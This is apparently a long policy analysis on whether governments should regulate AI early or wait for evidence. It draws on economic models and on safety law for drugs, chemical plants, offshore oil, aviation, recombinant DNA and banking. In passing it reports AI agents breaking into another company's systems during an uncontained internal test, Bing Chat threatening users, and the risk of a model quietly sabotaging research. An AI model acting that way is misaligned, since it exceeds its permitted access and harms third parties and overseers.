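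Lawmakers can reduce the advantage that regulation gives large companies by exempting small developers, although a small developer could still build a dangerous model. Requiring strong evidence before regulating also favours large companies, since they hold much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The concern about incumbents is a sound reason to keep rules narrow and to let outsiders write them, but it does not clearly favour waiting.

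### Benefits that people never receive

Delaying a useful drug can kill patients, just as approving a bad one can, but the deaths from delay are far less visible. Similarly, delaying an AI model that would have helped find a treatment harms people who will never know about it. Delay can also leave people less protected. In the opinion article *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that anyone worried by the break-in should want businesses and individuals to have the latest defensive tools.

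This argument is correct, and its strength depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 100 a year and the harm would be a loss of 1,000. A six-week delay forgoes benefits of about 12, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the harm by more than 1.2 percentage points. A three-year delay forgoes 300 and would have to lower the chance by more than 30 percentage points. Lost benefits are therefore a strong objection to long or open-ended pauses but a weak one to short delays for a specific safeguard.

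The alternatives to early rules, such as liability, can also discourage useful work. The economist Joshua Gans cites a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, in which patenting fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. A disaster could discourage even more of it. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that, without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and excessive regulation.

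### When using AI is the way to learn about it

Gans (2024) also makes the most precise argument against delay, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans assumes instead that they learn only by using it.

His model has two periods and one planner, who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage of d, which is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. The planner therefore learns nothing if nobody adopts it and knows whether it is harmful by the second period if everyone does. The planner discounts the second period by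 a factor of δ.

Suppose first that society can drop the technology if it proves harmful. Full adoption is then worth b − μd in the first period. In the second it is worth δ(1 − μ)b, because the planner continues only if the technology is harmless. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb).

The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus. With a benefit of 10, damage of 40 and δ of 0.9, the limit is about 39 per cent. Without learning, it would be b ÷ d, or 25 per cent. A planner who thinks the chance of harm is 30 per cent expects to lose 2 in the first period, but adopts anyway because the second period is worth 6.3.

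The result changes if sectors that adopt the technology can never give it up. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, using the same invented numbers.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the optimist, who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, becomes more cautious, while the mild pessimist, who puts it at 26 per cent, runs a partial trial. Faster adoption is clearly better only when people must use the technology to discover its harms, can stop using it afterwards, and do not face too much damage in the meantime. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 40, even a reversible technology would be worth adopting only if the chance of harm were below about 1.9 per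 cent.

Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and threats to cybersecurity, and he largely sets aside catastrophic risk from more general AI. His assumption is reasonable for effects on schools or work, which depend on how millions of people respond, so his argument holds there, at least for uses that people can abandon. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, he recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

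His assumption fits dangerous capabilities less well. OpenAI discovered what its agents could do during an internal test, before any customer had adopted the more capable model. Gans calls this "lab learning", and it gives no reason to speed up adoption. However, the test was not properly contained, and it damaged another company. If developers contain their tests properly, they can learn about such dangers without putting the public at risk.

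### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, and that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse. Their main defence against catastrophe is resilience, so they would put most of the effort into preparing society to withstand harm and adapt to it.

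*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, says that AI may spread slowly through workplaces but attackers don't have to wait for that. It argues that the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Its main example is software that automatically finds security flaws. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

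Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that adjustment can be painful. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. For AI, they want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help with security, and orders for synthetic biological material to be screened more closely. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI, and no matter which company made the model. They think trying to keep the capability from spreading would gain only a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require.

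They consider a government measure more "extraordinary" the more of three features it has: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. An if-then rule passed by a legislature has the first feature but not the third. It has the second when the danger is misuse by customers, but not when a developer's own agents break into someone else's systems. Even by this test, rules for containing models inside AI companies need less justification than limits on what the public may use.

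Critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it is a normal technology, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. A review in Jotwell notes that the argument does not apply to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes.

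A more practical difficulty is that resilience needs funding. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has an underwhelming record of providing it, and warn that if the government does not invest, it will be forced into more onerous measures. There were signs of such measures by August. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, described officials considering whether to limit open-source models, restrict the best systems to trusted partners and move control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. He expects more measures like these and fears that they will concentrate power.

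Building resilience makes sense on either side's assumptions, but it takes time, as safeguards do. A hospital cannot replace its software in a few weeks, and the human immune system cannot be patched like software. Holding back a model may give defenders a few more months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think testing before release could help in this way if companies do it well. The claim that society can adapt is therefore a good reason not to rely on developers' safeguards alone, but it justifies doing without them only for dangers that defenders can deal with quickly.

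### How much evidence a rule needs

In September 2024, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, tried to find a position between strong early regulation and none. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) proposed that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a "high evidentiary standard", without defining either phrase. It also proposed a blueprint matching conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. Like Karnofsky, the researchers hoped that people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on how to respond to it.

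The proposal sets four milestones: a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a list of possible policies, and the blueprint itself. Casper and colleagues reply that these are so vague that nobody could tell when they had been met, and that existing work arguably meets some of them. They also complain that the proposal did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

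Casper and colleagues mainly object that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to publish, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A government that relies on liability while it waits for evidence may therefore give companies a reason not to produce any. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their risks, tests and shutdown procedures, and would let courts compare each company's records with those of its peers. By their count, a government AI institute was the only one of their 15 measures that the United States had fully adopted by February 2025.

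Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, perhaps including a register of capable models, but they would first study which disclosures are worth requiring. Casper and colleagues have the better case here, because a badly chosen reporting duty does little harm and lawmakers can correct it. The high standard of evidence remains sensible for measures that would block a useful model for years.

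### Rules that both sides could accept

Both sides have reasons to want better measurement and a plan for acting on the results. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Their approach resembles the blueprint and gives people who expect trouble some of the preparation they want.

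Those who would wait for evidence depend most on incident reporting, because they cannot respond to accidents they never hear about. Yet reporting duties often begin only once the harm is serious. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the Act defines a serious incident as one involving harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face break-in. A near miss that caused no harm would not count, although people might learn just as much from it.

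Adaptive rules would partly answer the objection about lock-in. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, want regulation guided by humility and continuous learning. One method is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Another is to require a review whenever a specified measurement changes. Gans describes a third, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023. The government would set the outcome it wants and license several competing private regulators, and companies would have to hire one of them to achieve that outcome. The private regulators might be too lenient with their customers, so the government would still have to check their results.

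Each method reduces certainty. If a rule will expire in two years, a company may delay an expensive safeguard and lobby against renewal, and a divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse. It would be safer to let the detailed requirements expire while keeping the duties to test and report.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for waiting would be stronger if models with a feared capability were widely available for several years and attacks did not increase, or if most precautionary delays turned out to protect against nothing. It would also be stronger if accidents stayed small, became public quickly and did not recur after a fix. Signs that governments were funding resilience would strengthen it too, since the case depends on resilience.

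The case for committing early would be stronger if each new generation of models helped novices more in trials, or if attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders could repair them. It would also be stronger if accidents stayed small only by luck, or were discovered months after they happened.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, or that it carries no such risk. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 50 to about 49 per cent. Smaller accidents are much more informative. If a serious but limited accident has an 80 per cent chance of happening each year in the dangerous case and a 20 per cent chance in the safe case, a year without one lowers the probability of danger from 50 to 20 per cent, and a year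 with one raises it to 80. But if companies report only half of these accidents, a year without reports lowers it only to 40 per cent.

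## Industries that wrote their rules after disasters

People who want to wait for evidence can point to industries that became much safer by learning from accidents. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), Barrell, who then ran Britain's offshore safety regulator, wrote that companies and governments often notice gaps in the rules only after a major accident. The histories of medicines, chemical plants, oil platforms and aircraft mostly support him, but they also show how much harm came first and what kind of rules followed.

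### Medicines

Before 1938, an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the flavour, appearance and smell of this "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

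The American Medical Association heard of the deaths on 11 October, its laboratory identified the poison, and it warned the public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The 6 gallons that people drank had killed more than 100, so at the same rate the whole stock would have killed more than 4,000. But the FDA could seize the medicine only because its name, "elixir", implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Even a government that plans to react after harm therefore needs some legal powers beforehand.

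A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The new law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed them to sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days.

Under this law, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept thalidomide off the American market because she thought the tests were inadequate. The sedative caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere. But companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for experiments with almost no supervision. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way and that ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

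Ballentine credits the 1938 law with preventing a much larger tragedy. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, replies that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news of the harm arrived and would probably have approved it eventually. Both claims may be true. The review delayed approval long enough for Americans to learn from the harm in countries that had already allowed the drug. No country gets this advantage if a company releases an AI model worldwide on a single day, though the company could get some of it by starting with a small group of users.

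Congress responded to thalidomide with the drug amendments of 1962. These required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials on people, and stopped drugs from going on sale automatically when the agency missed its deadline. The trial rules addressed the way thalidomide had reached American patients, but the effectiveness requirement came from Senate hearings that began in 1959 and dealt with expensive drugs and exaggerated claims. A rule passed after a disaster doesn't necessarily address what caused it, because legislators may pass proposals they already have.

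### What the 1962 law cost

The best-known criticism of the amendments is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, which rises with prescription sales and spending on doctors. He also assumed that each year they introduce enough new formulas to close a fixed fraction of the gap between that number and the number already on the market. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated the fraction at about two-thirds. His model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and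 he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

Peltzman concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drugs. According to Seidman's summary, patients saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million because they had fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition between companies.

The FDA replied at a 1973 Senate hearing that the decline had started before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed stable. The first point was weak because Peltzman's model already accounted for most of the earlier fall, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The second depended on which drugs the FDA considered important. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the evidence generally did not support the idea that only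 marginal drugs had disappeared.

They did identify a serious flaw in Peltzman's method. His model includes only demand for drugs, so it counts anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and expensive. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious, even without a new law. This last effect is especially hard to separate from the law's because the same disaster prompted both.

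Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain, which began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They found no statistically significant fall in the productivity of British drug research after the 1963 change. With only 11 years of data, they could easily have missed an effect, but the result suggests that safety reviews may reduce innovation less than requiring proof of effectiveness does.

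Other critics looked at drugs that Americans received late. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx*, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Some of this delay came from how the agency worked. Seidman reports that a single official could block heart drugs and believed there were generally enough drugs already. The FDA began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and by 1974 one of its main critics, the pharmacologist William Wardell, said the agency had improved markedly.

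The FDA's commissioner also attributed excessive caution to pressure from Congress. He said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. An AI regulator could face the same pressure. Delaying an urgent product can be very costly. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving Covid-19 vaccines cost the United States about $1 trillion, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

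Peltzman's result is weaker evidence against prior approval than it may appear, because in his baseline years companies already had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and they still introduced more than 40 new ones a year. His criticism applies mainly to the proof of effectiveness and the removal of the deadline. An AI law modelled on the 1938 act would check for specified dangers within a fixed time and let customers judge whether a model is useful. Its weakness would be that an understaffed regulator could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

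### Chemical plants

In the 1970s, European countries had their own rules for chemical plants but no common system for preventing major accidents. Explosions killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974 and 14 at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975. In July 1976, a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. Nobody died immediately, but the authorities evacuated more than 600 people. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities that the cloud contained dioxin.

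European governments agreed on a common law in June 1982. It is usually called the Seveso directive, though CORDIS's *Control of major accident hazards involving dangerous substances* describes it as a response to all three accidents. IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) explains that companies had to prepare safety reports and emergency plans, and that people living nearby had to be told what to do in an accident.

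These duties depend on the quantity of dangerous substances at a site. Under the current version of the directive, a site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has basic duties, and one with 25 tonnes must also produce a full safety report. A company that keeps several toxic substances must divide the amount of each by its limit and add the results, so it can't avoid the rules by staying slightly below every limit. The directive applies if the total is 1 or more. The lower limit for ammonia is 50 tonnes, so a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is covered, because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1.

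This is an if-then rule that legislators adopted after a disaster. It applies to each new plant before it has had an accident, and an inspector can check the trigger by measuring what is in the tanks. The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on training compute, but that goes out of date, whereas 10 tonnes of chlorine will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is today. Adding up fractions of thresholds could be useful for AI, since a model that falls just short of several thresholds may be more dangerous than one that barely crosses one.

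The directive covered only the dangers that legislators had listed. From 1982, it excluded mining and other extraction, as EU Monitor notes. In 2000, a dam at a gold-processing site in Baia Mare, Romania, burst and released cyanide into rivers, and in 2003 legislators narrowed the exclusion. It is hard to measure how many accidents the directive has prevented, because major accidents are rare and every member state had to adopt the rules, leaving no similar country for comparison.

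### Offshore oil

The exclusion for extraction also exempted oil platforms from the safety reports that chemical plants had to produce. Britain's separate offshore rules mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures. The Department of Energy enforced them while also promoting oil production.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. The resulting leak caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. The firefighting water pumps did not start automatically because staff had switched them to manual to protect divers. Most of the physical evidence sank, so an inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen reconstructed the causes from testimony from survivors and other witnesses, according to IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*.

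Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). In a safety case, the operator must show that it manages safety adequately and has reduced the risks of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable. The government moved offshore regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, and made the new rules in November 1992. Operators had until the end of November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster, to get safety cases accepted for existing installations.

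HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found signs that the rules were working. By March 1995, the regulator had raised 588 issues that would or might prevent it from accepting a safety case, and it listed many resulting equipment improvements. On 13 installations with enough data, planned improvements would cut the expected number of deaths by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.2. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction.

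The 70 per cent is a prediction calculated by the operators' own staff and contractors. The 13 installations employed about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce. If everyone else had faced the same risk, about 50 people would have died each year, which is roughly the Piper Alpha death toll every three years. Britain has had only one offshore disaster on that scale, so either these installations were unusually dangerous or the calculations overstated the original risk.

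The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from the shock of the disaster. Nine of the 21 companies that HSE's outside researchers surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. The regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Some managers complained about the paperwork but still generally supported the approach, and 72 per cent of workers surveyed said it made them more confident that someone was managing the risks.

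Critics thought enforcement was too weak. Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered* reports that regulators found a list of safety failings on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Some of the failings went back almost a year, but the regulators only asked the owners to reply in writing within 28 days.

### Aviation

American law has required certificates of airworthiness since the late 1920s, so aviation had prior approval long before most of its current rules. Accidents have mainly changed what the certificate requires. In 1954, two British Comet airliners broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Regulators and manufacturers then paid far more attention to fatigue in new designs. In 1956, two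 airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Flying has since become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, researchers at MIT, estimated that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, navigation and training account for some of this, so it can't all be credited to regulation. But investigators found the causes of many crashes, and regulators applied those findings to other aircraft.

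Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

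The FAA had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software. Regulators delegate because manufacturers know their aircraft best and governments have too few specialists. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, and an approval based mainly on a developer's own tests and judgement could fail in the same way.

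The FAA also reacted too weakly to the first crash. In December 2018, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots and expected Boeing to change the software, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying and grounded it three days after the second crash. In December 2020, Congress limited what the FAA could delegate and gave it more control over which company employees could act on its behalf.

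### How quickly the rules came

The table shows how long governments took to pass or make the main rules after each disaster. For thalidomide, the count starts when the drug's German manufacturer withdrew it.

| Disaster | Rule | Months | Bill already under discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Drug law of 1938 | 8 | Yes |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Drug amendments of 1962 | 11 | Yes |
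| Seveso, 1976 | European directive of 1982 | 71 | No |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Safety case rules of 1992 | 52 | No |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Certification law of 2020 | 26 | No |

Congress acted fastest when it already had a bill. Five cases can't prove that having a bill ready made the difference, since a European directive needs the agreement of several governments and the Cullen inquiry alone took two years. But the pattern suggests a sensible compromise for people who think it is too early to regulate AI. Legislators could draft and debate a law now, even if they don't pass it until there is more evidence. They would need to keep the draft up to date, or they might pass a remedy for the wrong problem, as Congress partly did in 1962.

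### When reacting worked

Writing rules after accidents worked best when each accident did limited damage and investigators could find the cause. The elixir poisonings met both conditions, and the FDA could still collect nearly all of the medicine. The Comet crashes also met both, and investigators found the cause by reproducing the failure in a water tank.

The clearest failure is thalidomide, which its manufacturer sold in Germany from 1957 until late 1961. The harm became visible only months after a pregnant woman took the drug, and doctors took years to connect the two. Finding the cause is also not enough if nobody stops the product until it is fixed. Investigators suspected the 737 MAX's software within weeks of the first crash, but the aircraft kept flying, and a second crash killed 157 more people.

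Some AI accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, resemble the elixir poisonings. AI developers can keep detailed records of a model's actions, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft, though outside investigators need the power to demand them. But if a model quietly sabotages research or helps an attacker over many months, people may be as slow to trace the harm as doctors were with thalidomide. A recall like the FDA's also cannot retrieve published weights.

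None of these industries had an accident that could have killed millions of people, so their record is good evidence only about limited accidents.

### Why disasters led to prior approval

After these disasters, governments usually required or strengthened safety review in advance, rather than only punishing the company or banning the product. The 1938 drug law required a safety review before sale, and the 1962 amendments made that review stricter. Oil companies could no longer operate a platform without an accepted safety case. Aviation already had prior approval, and Congress strengthened the regulator's role in it after the 737 MAX crashes. The Seveso directive fits this pattern less well because its main requirements were to assess risks, plan for accidents and inform people.

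These histories are a poor argument for permanently relying on regulation after harm, because people who had seen a disaster generally wanted someone to check the next product before it could cause another. They were not necessarily right. Governments may overreact to highly visible deaths, and the dispute over the 1962 amendments shows that prior approval can also do serious harm.

Prior approval also works only if the regulator knows what to look for. A drug company can test a medicine on a few hundred patients before selling it to millions, and engineers can calculate how a platform would withstand a fire. Tests of AI models are less reliable. A safety case would probably suit AI better than a fixed list of tests, because the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient and the regulator can reject the explanation. But HSE's staff could judge safety cases partly because they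 understood fires, explosions and steel structures. An AI regulator would have to build comparable expertise while the models were still changing.

Approval also takes time. Before 1962, the FDA took about seven months on average to review a drug. A seven-month review for AI models would make the public wait longer for each improvement and might let foreign developers catch up. A review limited to dangerous capabilities, with a short deadline and the option of releasing a model to a few users first, would avoid much of this delay.

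## Industries that set limits in advance or policed themselves

Some industries adopted limits before any disaster, and others set up their own inspectors after one. The closest precedent for AI developers' commitments is in genetics. In 1974, scientists stopped some of their own experiments because of a danger nobody had yet observed.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to object because the plan involved E. coli, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the step involving E. coli, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

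By 1973, researchers had an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better assessed or could be contained. One kind would give bacteria new genes for making toxins or resisting antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might spread cancer. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might suffer. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

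About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume paused work on recombinant DNA. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. The standards would be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more. The table shows a simplified version of the scheme.

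| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
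| High | Work that could create a severe hazard to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, or toxin genes | Postpone the experiment |

This is very close to an if-then commitment, including the fallback when no adequate safeguard exists. At the meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the weakened bacteria as a new kind of safeguard. If the bacteria could not survive outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less. One group of researchers designed a safer virus for carrying genes, on paper, overnight.

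The agreement was hurried. The organisers wrote the statement during the last night, and the participants voted on it as the lunch bell rang. Fredrickson reports four or five votes against, including those of James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the letter asking for the pause. Watson had called for an end to the pause earlier in the week, and one of the organisers asked him what had changed in six months.

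The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Full guidelines followed in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories still needed physical barriers, because a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, of which about 10,000 might survive a spill.

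The NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978, after experience and further study had shown much smaller dangers than many had feared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can adopt precautions early and loosen them when the danger turns out to be small, but not that such precautions prevent disasters, because there would probably have been no disaster without them.

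### Why the pause held

Few people could do the experiments, and most of them knew one another. The pause also had a likely end, since the letter announcing it called for a conference early the next year. A scientist who waited would lose some months and could expect rivals to lose as much time.

After the pause ended, the NIH helped enforce the rules through its funding. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers had described how courts and workplace regulators might deal with an accident, which made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own. Legislators later proposed various controls, but none became law.

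The same scientists did not always keep promises that carried no penalty. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had earlier persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. According to Fredrickson, a number of those who signed the agreement did not follow it.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that some people already saw commercial possibilities in gene cloning, but nobody yet had a product to sell. Berg doubts that a similar conference would succeed today on questions where people have money at stake or deep ethical disagreements. He thinks Asilomar worked partly because the scientists settled the matter before lasting opposition could form.

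### Who was missing from Asilomar

Berg chose the guests, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer pause, but the conference never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, the article in Issues in Science and Technology that quotes him, argues that experts at Asilomar reduced a large question about the future of genetics to the one risk they understood best, an accidental escape from a laboratory.

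The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda, and the participants barely discussed ecology. They did not consider what would happen when companies deliberately released modified organisms, and genetically modified crops later caused decades of conflict. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union, which sent several scientists to Asilomar, secretly used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme in the following years.

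Berg replies that these problems were still far off while the experiments were about to begin, so a meeting of three and a half days had to concentrate on the urgent question. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it leaves open who was supposed to take up the other questions later, and the success of the narrow rules may have made it easier to leave them unaddressed. AI developers' frameworks have a similar weakness, because the companies choose which dangers to list.

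### Banks that run short of capital

American banking law has an if-then rule with much stronger enforcement. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It is meant to make regulators address capital shortages early and so limit losses to the deposit insurance fund, according to UNSW's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*.

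A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors do. The table gives two of the measures regulators use. The first counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
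| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by ordering a sale of shares, a merger or new management |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | 2% or less | The regulator must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

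Regulators can choose another course at the end if they document why it would protect the insurance fund better, but they cannot postpone the decision indefinitely. This addresses time inconsistency directly, because an official who would rather give a failing bank another year has to justify the exception in writing, and the bank cannot rewrite the threshold.

Prompt corrective action did badly in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed it in 2011. It found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it.

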